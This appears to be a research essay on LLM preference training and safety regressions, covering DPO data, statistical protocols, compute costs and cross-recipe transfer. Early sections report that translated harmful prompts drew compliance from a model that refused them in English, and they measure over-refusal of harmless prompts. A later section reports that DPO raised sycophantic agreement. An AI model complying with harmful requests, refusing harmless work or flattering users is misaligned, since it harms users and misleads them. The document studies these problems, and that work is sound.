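Ordinary safety tests can miss the effects of language as well as those of extra instructions. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned harmful English prompts into templates, translated them, and filled in the details again in up to 60 languages. They also produced harmless prompts from the same templates to measure unnecessary refusals.

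Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the 200 original HarmBench requests in English, but with 13.7% of the translated versions. On a second set of prompts, its compliance rate rose from 2.8% to 10.7%. Translation alone does not account for the whole difference, because the translated versions also had new details and sometimes new wording. Even so, the model's perfect English HarmBench score was a poor predictor of its behavior in other languages.

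The team then gave several models additional safety training, first with SFT and then with DPO on pairs sampled from the newly trained model. One of these models was the finished Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which had already been through Ai2's SFT, DPO and RL. The results therefore show what DPO does when the data target safety, but not which of Ai2's stages left the model vulnerable.

| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Harmful compliance: HarmBench / WildGuard prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts: HarmBench / WildGuard templates | GSM8K |
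|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 21.5 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 3.1 | 83.0 |
| After added SFT | 4.3 / 1.5 | 28.4 / 20.2 | 75.6 |
| After added SFT and DPO | 2.9 / 0.8 | 19.8 / 13.7 | 76.2 |

SFT made the model much safer, but it also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts and lowered its GSM8K score by more than seven points. DPO then reduced harmful compliance only slightly but removed about a third of the unnecessary refusals. Most of the loss in mathematics remained.

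The refusal figures are probably too high. In a small study by Neuwinger and colleagues, human raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some refusals of supposedly harmless prompts may be correct. Results also differed on OR-Bench, a separate English test, where the refusal rate rose from 26.4% after the added SFT to 49.8% after DPO. The released model refused 52.5% of those prompts before the added training, so the training as a whole changed little on that test. The researchers' judge considered about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts harmful.

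### Is the cause the loss or the pairs?

The evidence points more strongly to the preference pairs than to DPO itself. Xiao and Aranguri kept the DPO loss and the starting model fixed, removed 8% of the pairs, and eliminated most of the behaviour they were studying. In the multilingual study, DPO on pairs made for safety training reduced harmful compliance, so DPO does not always make a model less safe. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think both used length-normalized DPO, yet their safety averages moved in opposite directions. This comparison is weak because the models and the rest of the recipes also differed, but it is consistent with the other two results.

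Wrong labels may be only part of the problem with the pairs. Most prompts in a general preference mix are harmless, and for those, answering is better than refusing. A model could learn from correct labels that answering is usually better, then apply that lesson to harmful requests. This would explain why the Goodfire models refused all kinds of requests less often. It might also explain why the OLMo 2 model still gave harmful responses 2.9% of the time after the 30,000 suspicious pairs were removed, although the ranking could have missed some bad pairs. If the model is overgeneralizing, correcting labels won't be enough, and the mix will need more pairs in which refusing is the right response. Ai2 attributes only "part of" Olmo's safety regression to the pairs that Goodfire found.

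The effect of DPO can also depend on earlier training. The Goodfire team found that DPO made Llama-3.1-8B more willing to write a strange kind of fan fiction, even after they filtered the relevant examples out of the preference data. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. Their explanation is that SFT had taught the behaviour and that other, related preference pairs brought it out. The evidence is not conclusive, because the filter searched for text patterns and may have missed some examples. But a team that inspects only its preference pairs could overlook a problem that began in SFT.

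It is harder to tell how much the loss matters because none of these studies trained on the same pairs with different preference losses. When a refusal is the rejected response, DPO directly lowers its probability relative to the compliant one. SFT on the chosen responses would teach compliance without directly training against the refusal, so bad pairs might do less damage. A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels might also help. A useful experiment would train the same SFT model with several losses, each with and without the suspicious pairs, and measure both kinds of safety error. If removing the pairs helped much more under DPO than under the other losses, the DPO loss would be partly responsible for the damage.

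The published attribution results also stop after the preference stage. Tülu 3 405B was one point below its SFT safety average after RLVR, while Olmo 3 Think gained three more points during RL, so later training may reverse a safety loss in one recipe but not in another. Running the same RL stage on the original OLMo 2 DPO model and on the version trained without the 30,000 pairs would show whether removing those pairs still affects the finished model's safety.

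## How should a test inside a full recipe be designed, and what does it cost?

Most comparisons so far rest on one or two training runs per condition, and the team that built the recipe usually ran them. An outside group can do a stricter test because Ai2 has released its models at every stage. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues published the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints at all three sizes, with the training code, preference pairs and RL prompts. Ettinger and colleagues did the same for Olmo 3. A small group can therefore start from a strong SFT model and pay only for the compute to run the stages it wants to study.

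### A protocol for released checkpoints

Suppose the group wants to know whether a new preference method improves on the recipe's own. It could proceed as follows:

1. Evaluate the released SFT and DPO models, then retrain the recipe's own preference stage from the SFT model with the published data and settings. The result should match the released DPO model to within the normal variation between runs.
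2. Before training anything else, write down the main outcome, the largest acceptable loss in each skill, the number of runs, and a set of benchmarks to leave untouched until the end.
3. Tune both methods on the remaining benchmarks (the development suite), trying the same number of configurations for each.
4. Train the best configuration of each method again with five new random seeds.
5. Run the same RL stage from three of the five checkpoints for each method, picked by seed number and not by score.
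6. Compare the finished models on the development suite, and only then on the untouched benchmarks.

The reproduction in step 1 matters because a new method can easily beat a baseline that the group has set up wrongly. For Olmo 3, the group should take the data and settings from the paper, because the model cards can differ from it. Ai2's model card for the 32B Think DPO model names the 7B datasets, although Ettinger and colleagues list separate 32B ones. The card also reports an OMEGA score of 50.8 for the final 32B model, while the paper reports 50.6, so rerunning every evaluation is safest.

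Even when both methods are tuned equally, DPO still has an advantage, because the original developers chose the preference data by running DPO on it. With equal tuning, the group can at least avoid adding to that advantage, or reversing it by tuning only the new method.

"The same RL stage" also needs a definition. Using one fixed set of prompts for all runs isolates the effect of the preference method. The number of steps should be fixed too, but runs with the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. In a typical Olmo 3 run, each RL step took about 1,000 seconds because generating the answers took that long, while the weight update took 125 seconds. A preference method that lengthens answers therefore makes every later RL step slower, so the group should report GPU-hours alongside scores.

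This design compares two preference methods. To test whether either is better than skipping the preference stage, the group would add three RL runs that start directly from the SFT model, as in Olmo 3's four-model comparison.

### Which gains are larger than the noise?

A benchmark score would change if the model answered the same questions again, if the test had contained other questions of the same kind, or if the group had repeated the training. Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect of answering again. For the effect of the questions, the usual estimate for two models with scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ questions is

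$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

GPQA comes in sets of 198, 448 and 546 questions, and Ettinger and colleagues don't specify which they used in their summary of evaluation settings. Their scores suggest it was the set of 448. In their tests of Think SFT mixes and their comparison of DPO with further SFT, all 13 GPQA scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 448. Most are impossible with 198 questions, and three are impossible with 546.

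The table applies the formula to the DPO stage of 7B Think, whose scores are means of three evaluation runs.

| Benchmark | Questions | Change after DPO | Standard error, answering again | Standard error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 612 | +7.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | +2.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 448 | +2.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
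| IFEval | 541 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | +3.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | +5.0 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | +5.1 | not reported | 12.6 |

Every change for which the first standard error is available is more than twice that error, so these two checkpoints probably differ on these particular questions. Only the changes on MATH and LiveCodeBench are more than twice the second standard error, so the other six could disappear on a new set of questions.

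The figures for AIME are a little too high because the model attempts each question 32 times, and averaging removes some of the luck, though not much. A model that solved every AIME question on 70% of attempts would see its score vary by about 1.5 points between evaluation runs, but Ettinger and colleagues measured a typical variation of 0.54. This suggests that models solve some questions nearly every time and others almost never, in which case 32 attempts at each of the 30 questions provide little more information than one attempt at each.

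AIME also makes the overall average noisy. In the four-model comparison, DPO's gain after RL was 2.2 points on ten benchmarks. The formula gives that gain a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the two AIME tests contribute almost 90% of the variance. Without them, the gain is still 2.2 points and the standard error falls to 0.8, although GPQA alone contributes over 40% of the remaining variance. A group could decide in advance to combine all its mathematics tests into one score that gives larger tests more weight.

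Ettinger and colleagues did something similar for their pretrained models. They collected 23,000 scores from 70 outside models, grouped benchmarks that ranked those models alike, and adjusted the groups by hand. They also dropped a benchmark from the average if its noise dominated the total.

### Comparing answers question by question

The formula above treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. Because both answer the same questions, the group can get a more precise result by comparing them one question at a time. If $b$ questions are solved only by the new model and $c$ only by the old one, the difference in score is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

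$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Questions that both models solve, or both fail, add no noise to a paired comparison. Suppose two models disagree on 90 of GPQA's 448 questions, with the new model winning 51 and the old one 39. The new model leads by 2.7 points. Pairing reduces the standard error of that lead from 3.3 points to 2.1, but the lead would still not be convincing.

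For AIME, the group would compare the two models' success rates over the 32 attempts at each question. If the difference had a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, the standard error for one year's test would be 2.7 points instead of about 12. With pairing, the five-point AIME gains could be suggestive rather than meaningless. The published averages don't allow this calculation, but anyone can do it by running the released checkpoints.

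Testing many benchmarks also raises the chance of at least one false positive, which reaches 40% with ten independent benchmarks and the usual 5% threshold. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.5%, which requires a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The largest gain from DPO after RL in the four-model comparison, 7.5 points on GPQA, falls short at 2.3 unpaired standard errors. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it applies the 0.5% threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. The simplest remedy is to name one main outcome in advance, such as the average after RL, and treat individual benchmarks as secondary.

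### How much do repeated training runs differ?

A larger test can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. When Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's SFT stage with different seeds, the 8B average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, but the 70B average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. That 2.6-point range is almost three quarters of what preference tuning added at 70B. The released 70B SFT model scores 72.6, the top of the range. If both preference methods start from this model, the variation between seeds stays out of the comparison, but the result then applies to one unusually good checkpoint.

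Preference runs from a single checkpoint also vary. In Li's corrected runs on a 1.5B model, DPO scored 49.6, 49.4 and 48.2 on GSM8K with three seeds, while KTO scored 51.3, 53.2 and 48.9. A study with one run of each could have found KTO five points ahead or 0.7 points behind.

Li had to make these runs because the original repeats were copies of each other. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples, uses a seed of 0 unless the program passes it another one. Li's framework didn't, so every repeat saw the same examples in the same order and made identical updates. DPO scored exactly 51.18% three times, which made the results look perfectly stable, but the original scores were unusually high for both methods. All three corrected DPO runs scored lower, and SimPO's corrected runs scored below its original 43.4%.

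Li suspects that the same mistake affects other studies that train on several GPUs. It is easy to catch, because two runs with different seeds should have different losses within the first few steps. Li's repair does not explain why, in the sweep of DPO variants, the 12 whose training losses were identical on all five seeds still varied in accuracy, by a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. Identical models that always output the most likely next token should have scored almost identically.

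The number of runs a group needs depends on this spread. If scores have a standard deviation $s$ between runs, detecting a true difference $\delta$ four times out of five takes roughly

$$k\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method, and slightly more when $k$ is small. The three corrected DPO runs have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. (Li prints 0.61, which comes from dividing by the number of runs instead of one less, and so understates the spread.) At 0.75, a one-point difference takes about nine runs per method. At 2.3, the spread of DPO in the larger sweep, it takes more than 80.

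With a spread of 0.75 points, the protocol could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 points from its five preference runs per method, and about 2.3 points from its three RL runs. DPO's 2.2-point gain after RL in Olmo 3 would be borderline even in this design. No published result gives the spread for Olmo 3's full RL stage. It may be larger than 0.75 points, because the training system updates the model's weights while the model is still generating answers, so small differences in timing can change a run even when the seed is the same.

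### Choosing the winner and checking it on new tests

Picking the best of several runs inflates its score. If eight configurations are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the best score will on average be 1.4 standard deviations above their true level, compared with 0.6 for the best of two. With a standard deviation of 0.75 points, a method with eight attempts would beat an identical method with two by about 0.6 points on average. In Tülu 3's early comparison, length-normalized DPO had six attempts and plain DPO had one. Equal tuning inflates both methods' scores by the same amount if their results are equally variable, and retraining the chosen configurations with new seeds removes the inflation.

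New seeds do not correct for choices that specifically suit the development benchmarks. The group needs unseen tests for that, like those in Tülu 3. At 8B, preference tuning improved scores on those tests about half as much as on the development suite, but at 70B the improvement was nearly as large.

The smaller gain at 8B may reflect more than overfitting, because the unseen tests are also harder and may leave a model less room to improve. Comparing two preference methods on both suites partly avoids this problem. If the new method leads on the development suite but not on the unseen one, its tuning probably suited the development tests.

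An unseen suite can serve this purpose only once. GPQA and AGIEval English were unseen tests for Tülu 3, but Ettinger and colleagues used both to develop Olmo 3. They describe IFBench as unseen, yet their RL prompts include constraints from IFBench's training set. For a test on Olmo 3, MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Mathematics would be better, because the team held both out when developing the pretrained models and kept them out of its post-training suite. Competition problems published after the checkpoints, such as AIME 2026, are another option. The group would have to find its own unseen safety tests.

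### Setting a limit on regressions

A common rule is to accept a new method if no skill falls significantly. This rewards imprecise tests, because even a large loss on AIME would rarely be significant. It is better to fix the largest acceptable loss for each skill and require evidence that the true loss is smaller. If the limit is $\Delta$ and the measured difference between the new method and the old one is $\hat d$, the new method passes when

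$$\hat d-1.645\,\text{SE}>-\Delta$$

This allows a 5% chance of passing a method whose true loss equals the limit.

The limit $\Delta$ must be about 2.5 standard errors for a method that truly matches the old one to have an 80% chance of passing. If two models disagree on 5% of MATH's questions, the paired standard error is 0.3 points, so a limit of one point is realistic. In the GPQA example above, the limit would have to be over five points, which is too loose to guard against meaningful losses. The group would need to combine GPQA with other knowledge tests or use a larger test. Variation between training runs increases the standard errors further.

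Because a method must stay within every limit, checking more skills makes it harder for a good method to pass, without making it easier for a bad one. If a method has an 80% chance of passing in each of eight skills and the results are independent, it passes all eight only 17% of the time. A few broad skills with large tests are therefore more useful than a long list of benchmarks. Safety should have two limits, one for harmful compliance and one for unnecessary refusals.

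### What the protocol costs

Published training times give a basis for estimating the cost. A node here is a machine with eight GPUs.

| Training run | Time and hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 10 hours on 8 H100s | 80 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 19 hours on 64 H100s | 1,216 |
| Tülu 3 comparison, DPO | 4 hours on 1 node | 32 |
| Tülu 3 comparison, PPO | 28 hours on 2 nodes | 448 |
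| Olmo 3 7B Think, one pass over the RL data, early software | 14 days on 9 nodes | 24,200 |
| The same, improved software | 7 days on 5 nodes | 6,700 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, extended RL only | 21 days on 224 GPUs | 112,900 |

The final 7B Think RL run took about 15 days, and the team later matched its performance in 6 days with newer software. Most of the speed-up came from keeping the GPUs busy. The old system waited for the longest answer in each batch, which could waste more than half of the computation, and it stopped generating answers whenever the weights changed. A group with less efficient software could pay several times as much for the same experiment.

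Estimating the protocol's compute requires some assumptions. Tülu 3's RLVR stage also uses PPO, so the 448 GPU-hours of the PPO comparison are a rough guide to one 8B run. For Olmo 3, 1,000 RL steps, as in the four-model comparison, would take about 4,800 GPU-hours on the newer software. Ettinger and colleagues don't give the time for 7B DPO, but scaling down from the 32B model, where a sweep took 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, suggests about 190 GPU-hours. They used 10% to 20% of their compute for evaluation while developing the 7B model.

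| Part of the protocol | Tülu 3 8B, GPU-hours | Olmo 3 7B Think, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning, 8 configurations per method | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| Five new seeds per method | 800 | 1,900 |
| Three RL runs per method | 2,700 | 28,800 |
| Evaluation | 500–1,200 | 3,700–8,400 |
| Total | 5,300–6,000 | 37,000–42,000 |

The Tülu 3 version costs about $11,000 to $12,000 and the Olmo 3 version $75,000 to $84,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Li assumes about $3, which would raise both costs by about half. Three more RL runs from the SFT model would add about 1,300 GPU-hours for Tülu 3 and 14,400 for Olmo 3, not counting evaluation. These totals leave out failed runs and debugging, which can be considerable. For example, the 32B Olmo 3 team lost at least one of its five days of RL to instability.

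A small academic group could plausibly afford the Tülu 3 version, but that recipe is dated. Its model writes short answers, and its RL covers only mathematics and instruction following. The Olmo 3 version is closer to how developers now train reasoning models, but RL takes up about 85% of its training cost, so any large saving has to come from RL.

### Cheaper substitutes

Even Ettinger and colleagues lacked the resources to test every choice with full RL runs. They trained on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps from an intermediate SFT checkpoint, tested most changes to the algorithm on mathematics alone, and only occasionally ran the full mixture. Each of these shortcuts can make a worse preference method look better.

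Cutting the Olmo 3 runs to 300 steps would reduce the compute for the six RL runs from 28,800 GPU-hours to about 8,600. But a short run gives the weaker starting model less time to catch up, so it will tend to exaggerate how much of a preference gain survives. It can also miss a method that starts slowly. When the team revised its set-up for running RL directly on the pretrained 7B model, it allowed longer answers and stopped ignoring those that hit the length limit. The new version improved more slowly at first but finished higher, so a group that stopped early would have kept the old one. Short runs are more useful for narrowing the choice, for example by trying the two best configurations of each method in RL before doing full runs with one of them.

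Using only mathematics prompts avoids running code and having a language model grade chat answers, but it changes what the test measures. The starting models are most likely to converge in mathematics, so a method that mainly improves mathematics may look useless. Skills outside the training data can also change differently than they would in a mixed run. A mathematics-only run can test whether a method speeds up learning in mathematics, but its results for chat or instruction following are weak evidence about the full recipe.

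Smaller models offer the largest savings. Li's study of about 240 runs took roughly 235 GPU-hours, or about $705, and a preference run on the 1.5B model took between 14 and 27 minutes. At that price, a group can afford dozens of seeds to find out whether a method is unstable or very sensitive to its settings. More runs make the small-model result more precise, but the group still can't assume that the same method will win at 7B, given how much Li's rankings changed with model size and scoring.

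The group could also reduce compute by testing 7B Olmo 3 Instruct instead of Think. Instruct's RL stage ran for 450 steps rather than 1,400 and allowed at most about 8,000 tokens per answer rather than 32,000. Ettinger and colleagues don't report how long it took, but both differences should greatly reduce the compute it needs. The group could then keep the full mixture of prompts and the full length of the run. However, the tighter token limit may favor preference methods that teach concise answers, so the best method could differ for Think.

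## Do results from one open recipe carry over to other recipes and to AI companies' pipelines?

A finding about the preference stage of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 can help other developers only if their pipelines have a similar stage, and some pipelines no longer do. Ettinger and colleagues noted that most open reasoning recipes before Olmo 3 skipped preference tuning. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that developers often skip it when they train with verifiable rewards or build agents, which are models that use tools over several steps.

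Verma's reason is that preference tuning teaches taste, and that when a program can check whether an answer is right, a learned judge of quality adds little and gives the model something to exploit. But preference pairs can teach more than taste. In Olmo 3 Think, most of DPO's gain before RL came from mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers. Verma's advice also rests on one author's small training runs, and Verma's production web agent still goes through SFT, DPO and RL. Its preference pairs come from guardrails (checks on the agent's behaviour).

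### Where recipes now put the preference stage

Mistral and NVIDIA both still use preference training, but they don't always put it before RL. In *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning versions of Mistral's 3-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models go through SFT and two stages of GRPO before online DPO. NVIDIA has used both orders within one model family. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of answers people prefer, at the end of RL. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), which covers a model for text, images and video, puts preference optimization straight after SFT.

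The chipmaker AMD followed Olmo 3's order of post-training stages for its own model, described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). Prignano and colleagues did the same for Limite 1B, at least up to the first RL run.

| Model | Developer | Stages after the first SFT or distillation stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, Olmo 3 | Ai2 | DPO → RL |
| Instella-MoE | AMD | DPO → instruction-following RL → distillation |
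| Limite 1B | Paradigma | DPO → two RL runs → two short SFT stages → RL |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | NVIDIA | Preference optimization → text RL → image RL → omni-RL → text RL |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | Mistral | RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning → general RL → online DPO |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | RLVR → software-engineering RL → RLHF |

In Verma's summaries, two other well-known recipes, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, alternate imitation and RL and have no separate preference stage. But RL can also supply a preference signal. In Ministral 3's general RL stage, a language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the share it meets. A recipe without DPO may therefore still train a model to write answers that a judge prefers.

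Stages with the same name can also use very different data. For Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, NVIDIA sampled responses to visual problems and labelled each one by whether its final answer was correct. The loss combines DPO with a second term that scores each response separately. Tülu 3's findings about judges and chat prompts provide little evidence about a stage like that.

The order of stages also changes which open results matter. A developer who runs RL last needs to know whether the preference gain survives it, while one who runs preference tuning last needs to know whether it damages the reasoning that RL trained. Mistral put preference tuning last because its reasoning models lagged in ordinary conversation. Olmo 3's 32B models had a related problem, since they lost chat performance during RL. Online DPO after GRPO substantially improved the 8B and 14B Ministral models on chat benchmarks,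 but the published comparison covers only chat, not reasoning. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar online DPO step and reports that mathematical reasoning survived it, with pass rates of 52.5% on AIME and 32.5% on AIME 2025 afterwards.

A published order of training stages is weak evidence that the order is best. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that running RL on all tasks at once was more stable and gave better results than NVIDIA's earlier approach of separate stages, which often made some skills worse. Yet a few months later, Nemotron 3 Super had a separate stage for software engineering. The stated reason was practical, since these tasks take much longer to run and would have slowed everything else down.

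NVIDIA also tested RLVR on an SFT model without DPO in between. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that RLVR matched or beat a heavily fine-tuned SFT model in every domain tested. This shows that RL can add to SFT without a preference stage, as it did in Olmo 3's four-model comparison, but not whether DPO would have added more.

A team would have to train the same model in both orders to separate the effect of stage order from the effect of the stages themselves. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this, comparing SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in each order. To isolate the effect of the last stage, the study normally uses balanced data in the earlier ones, so that most models reach the last stage without a strong leaning. But the study measures only value preferences, and its models answer by picking a numbered option.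 A developer would need to run the same five paths with long answers and tests of mathematics, code and chat.

### What happened when others reused Olmo 3's pairs

AMD and Paradigma both applied Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to models they had pretrained themselves, which is the closest thing to a direct test of transfer. AMD's first attempt used the pairs for the 7B Think model with Ai2's learning rate and β. Training converged normally, but the resulting model was less accurate than the SFT model. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy when the team applied it to a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights.

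Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In most layers, a small router sends each token to 6 of 64 "experts" (separate blocks of weights). During pretraining, two mechanisms spread tokens about evenly across the experts. One adds a small term to the loss, and the other adjusts a bias on each expert's routing score after every step. Liu and colleagues suspected that both were too strong for DPO's very low learning rate. This is plausible because a bias that moves by 0.001 per step can shift by several tenths over a few hundred steps, while DPO barely changes the other weights.

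The AMD team compared two DPO runs that differed only in whether load balancing was on. The top-ranked expert differed from the SFT model's for 54% of tokens with load balancing on and 5% with it off. After the team switched off both mechanisms, DPO improved helpfulness and response quality and preserved reasoning. The experiment does not show which of the two mechanisms caused the problem. The team also claims a smaller benefit than Ai2, whose DPO stage raised Olmo 3's scores in mathematics and coding. But if the AMD team had stopped after its first run, it would have wrongly concluded that the method did not transfer.

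Instella-MoE's recipe was only partly independent of Olmo 3's, because more than three quarters of the examples in its main SFT stage came from Olmo 3's SFT data. It therefore tests the preference data on a new base model and architecture, but after SFT on much of the same data.

The later stages differ more. Because the DPO model was already strong in mathematics and general reasoning, the AMD team ran RL only on instruction following. The team then trained the DPO model on its own answers, using the RL model as the teacher for instruction-following prompts and a frozen copy of the DPO model as the teacher for all others. This procedure was designed to preserve what the model had learned from DPO. In Olmo 3, RL without DPO closed about half of the gap in mathematics and coding, but that result can't be applied to a recipe whose RL doesn't target those skills.

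Limite 1B used only some of Olmo 3's DPO settings. Prignano and colleagues kept the β of 5 but raised the learning rate to 3e-6, almost 40 times that of Olmo 3 7B Think, and trained for 140 updates on about 18,000 mathematics pairs. DPO still improved mathematics when the limit on answer length was high enough, but they report no run that skipped DPO, so the finished model might have been just as good without it.

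Both cases suggest that the idea behind Olmo 3's pairs transfers better than the training settings do. Neither team compared those pairs with a different preference method on its own model, so the cases do not show that delta learning would have outperformed other methods there.

### Size and base model

There is direct evidence that the starting model matters. However, in the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues, the three best preference datasets kept their order between a Llama and a Qwen model. This is encouraging, but both models were about the same size and had gone through the same SFT. Results that include RL may transfer less well. In the release post for Ettinger and colleagues' model, Lambert mentions doubts about RLVR results on Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on some mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. A method that seems to prepare Qwen for RL may do less for a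 model that wasn't pretrained on those benchmarks.

Results can change with model size even within one model family. Tülu 3 needed different preference mixes and learning rates at 8B and 70B, and DPO raised the MATH score at both sizes but lowered it at 405B. Mistral applied online DPO to 3B, 8B and 14B reasoning models and found significant improvement on public benchmarks only at the two larger sizes. The 3B model was also more sensitive to training settings, so better tuning might have helped. Li's rankings of losses also changed between small models, though the reasons are unclear.

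These results are a good reason to retune a method at each model size, but they don't show what happens at the size of a leading company's largest model. Lambert limits his conclusion that neither SFT nor RL is enough alone to "intermediate model scales", meaning the 7B and 32B models of Olmo 3.

### Stronger teachers

Open recipes rely on SFT examples from stronger models. A company that trains one of the best models has fewer stronger models to learn from, although it can use its own larger or more specialized ones. This difference could change how much a preference stage adds.

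Mistral has tested part of this question. During SFT, its Ministral 3 Instruct models learn to match the next-token probabilities of a larger Mistral model, the teacher. Mistral compared a version of the teacher that had only been through SFT with one that had also been preference-tuned. The preference-tuned teacher always produced substantially better students, and they kept this advantage after their own preference tuning.

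A model can therefore get some of the benefits of preference tuning before its own preference stage. This may have happened with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, because finished assistants and reasoning models wrote much of their SFT data. A company without such a teacher might gain more from its own preference stage than the open results suggest. This argument is only plausible, because Mistral varied the teacher but did not measure how that changed the gain from preference tuning.

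Delta learning is especially attractive here because it does not require the chosen response to be better than what the model could write itself. In the main Tülu 3 experiment, however, the student had 8 billion parameters, and many models could have written better answers. Training a model that has no stronger teacher would test the idea where it would be most useful.

### Much longer RL

The longer RL run for Olmo 3's 32B Think model erased all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. No matching run started from the SFT model, so the evidence indicates the direction of longer RL's effect but not its size.

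Some effects of DPO do persist through later training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often models agree with a user when they should not. In the 7B Olmo 3 model, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Rewarding correct mathematics answers does little to discourage sycophancy, so this result fits the pattern in Olmo 3's benchmark scores, where DPO's advantage lasted best on skills that RL barely changed.

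A company's RL stage may be much longer and may include tasks that open recipes lack, such as the long software-engineering tasks in Nemotron 3 Super. Such training would plausibly erase more of DPO's advantage in coding, but so far this is only an argument, without experimental evidence.

### Repeated rounds and fresh pairs

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 train on preference pairs that the developers finalized before the preference-training stage began. A company can instead collect preferences on its current model's answers, train on them, and collect again. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this could matter because training on other models' answers can show a model behaviour it would rarely produce itself, while training on its own answers corrects its behaviour in situations it actually gets into.

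Online DPO takes this to its limit by making new pairs throughout training. For Ministral 3, the reward model estimates the probability $p$ that answer $a$ is better than answer $b$. The loss uses that probability instead of declaring one answer the winner. Leaving out Mistral's rescaling of β, and writing $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the DPO rewards of the two answers, it has the form

$$-p\log\sigma(r_a-r_b)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_b-r_a)$$

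This loss is lowest when $r_a-r_b=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the reward model gives a 90% probability that $a$ is better, the target gap is about 2.2. If it rates the two responses equally, the target is zero. With fixed labels, as in Olmo 3, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A loss designed to tolerate wrong labels might therefore do well on Olmo 3's pairs but add little to Mistral's method, which already allows for uncertainty.

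Fresh answers also expose faults specific to one model. Mistral's models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly, and the team automatically treated any such answer as the loser in its pair. Pairs written by other models would rarely contain the same fault. The Phoenix-VL team also used online DPO to reduce endless answers and reports a final rate of 3.8%.

Mistral says that online DPO aligned its models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO did, but it gives no figures. Lambert and colleagues found that online DPO improved mathematics performance little or not at all. The two teams used different reward models and had different goals for the method, so their results need not conflict. Neither team tested several rounds of human labelling, in which the raters' standards may change as the answers improve. The claim that such rounds would change the ranking of methods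 is still untested.

### Private human preferences

A company may have large numbers of judgements from its own raters and users, whereas Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 labelled their pairs automatically. The source of the pairs can change a model's behaviour even within a single recipe. In the sycophancy study, training the same SFT model only on Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training it only on the GPT-judged pairs. But neither source used human labels, so the comparison doesn't show what effect human labels would have. People may favour flattery more or less than a language model does when judging responses.

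Human evaluations can also affect which training stages a company adopts. Online DPO did not significantly improve the 3B Ministral reasoning model's scores on public benchmarks, but the resulting model did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, and Mistral released it. An outside group with only the public scores would probably have predicted that Mistral would drop the stage.

### Can open recipes predict adoption?

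Open recipes are useful stand-ins for companies' pipelines partly because they provide checkpoints from every stage, which companies that release only finished models don't. The training methods are also similar. Ai2, Mistral, NVIDIA and AMD all combine imitation, some form of preference training and RL, and they share several algorithms. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 Think models score within one or two points of Qwen3 models of similar size. AMD, a large company, has also adopted a method from an open recipe by reusing delta-learning pairs.

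But that case is a small, fully open model whose developers wanted to use public data. Companies with secret data and larger budgets may choose differently even if they accept every open result. Lambert defends DPO as cheap, stable and easy to iterate on, and cost was also a large part of why Tülu 3's developers preferred it to PPO. A company that can afford PPO may reasonably choose RL for its preference stage, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super. Open recipes also lag behind company pipelines. Tülu 3 dates from 2024, and its RL stage has none of the long agent tasks that now take up a separate stage at NVIDIA.

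Open recipes are better at showing what can go wrong than at predicting which loss a company will use. For example, they can reveal that a learning rate doesn't suit a larger model or that a preference stage encourages flattery. If a failure appears in several open recipes, it is worth checking for in any pipeline. A one-point lead for one loss over another is much less likely to carry over, because pipelines differ in data, model size and later training.

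Even companies that release weights may withhold the checkpoints needed to test whether a result carries over to their pipelines. Mistral released base, instruct and reasoning versions of Ministral 3, but not the reasoning model's checkpoint between GRPO and online DPO, so outsiders can't repeat or extend the comparison of the model before and after online DPO.
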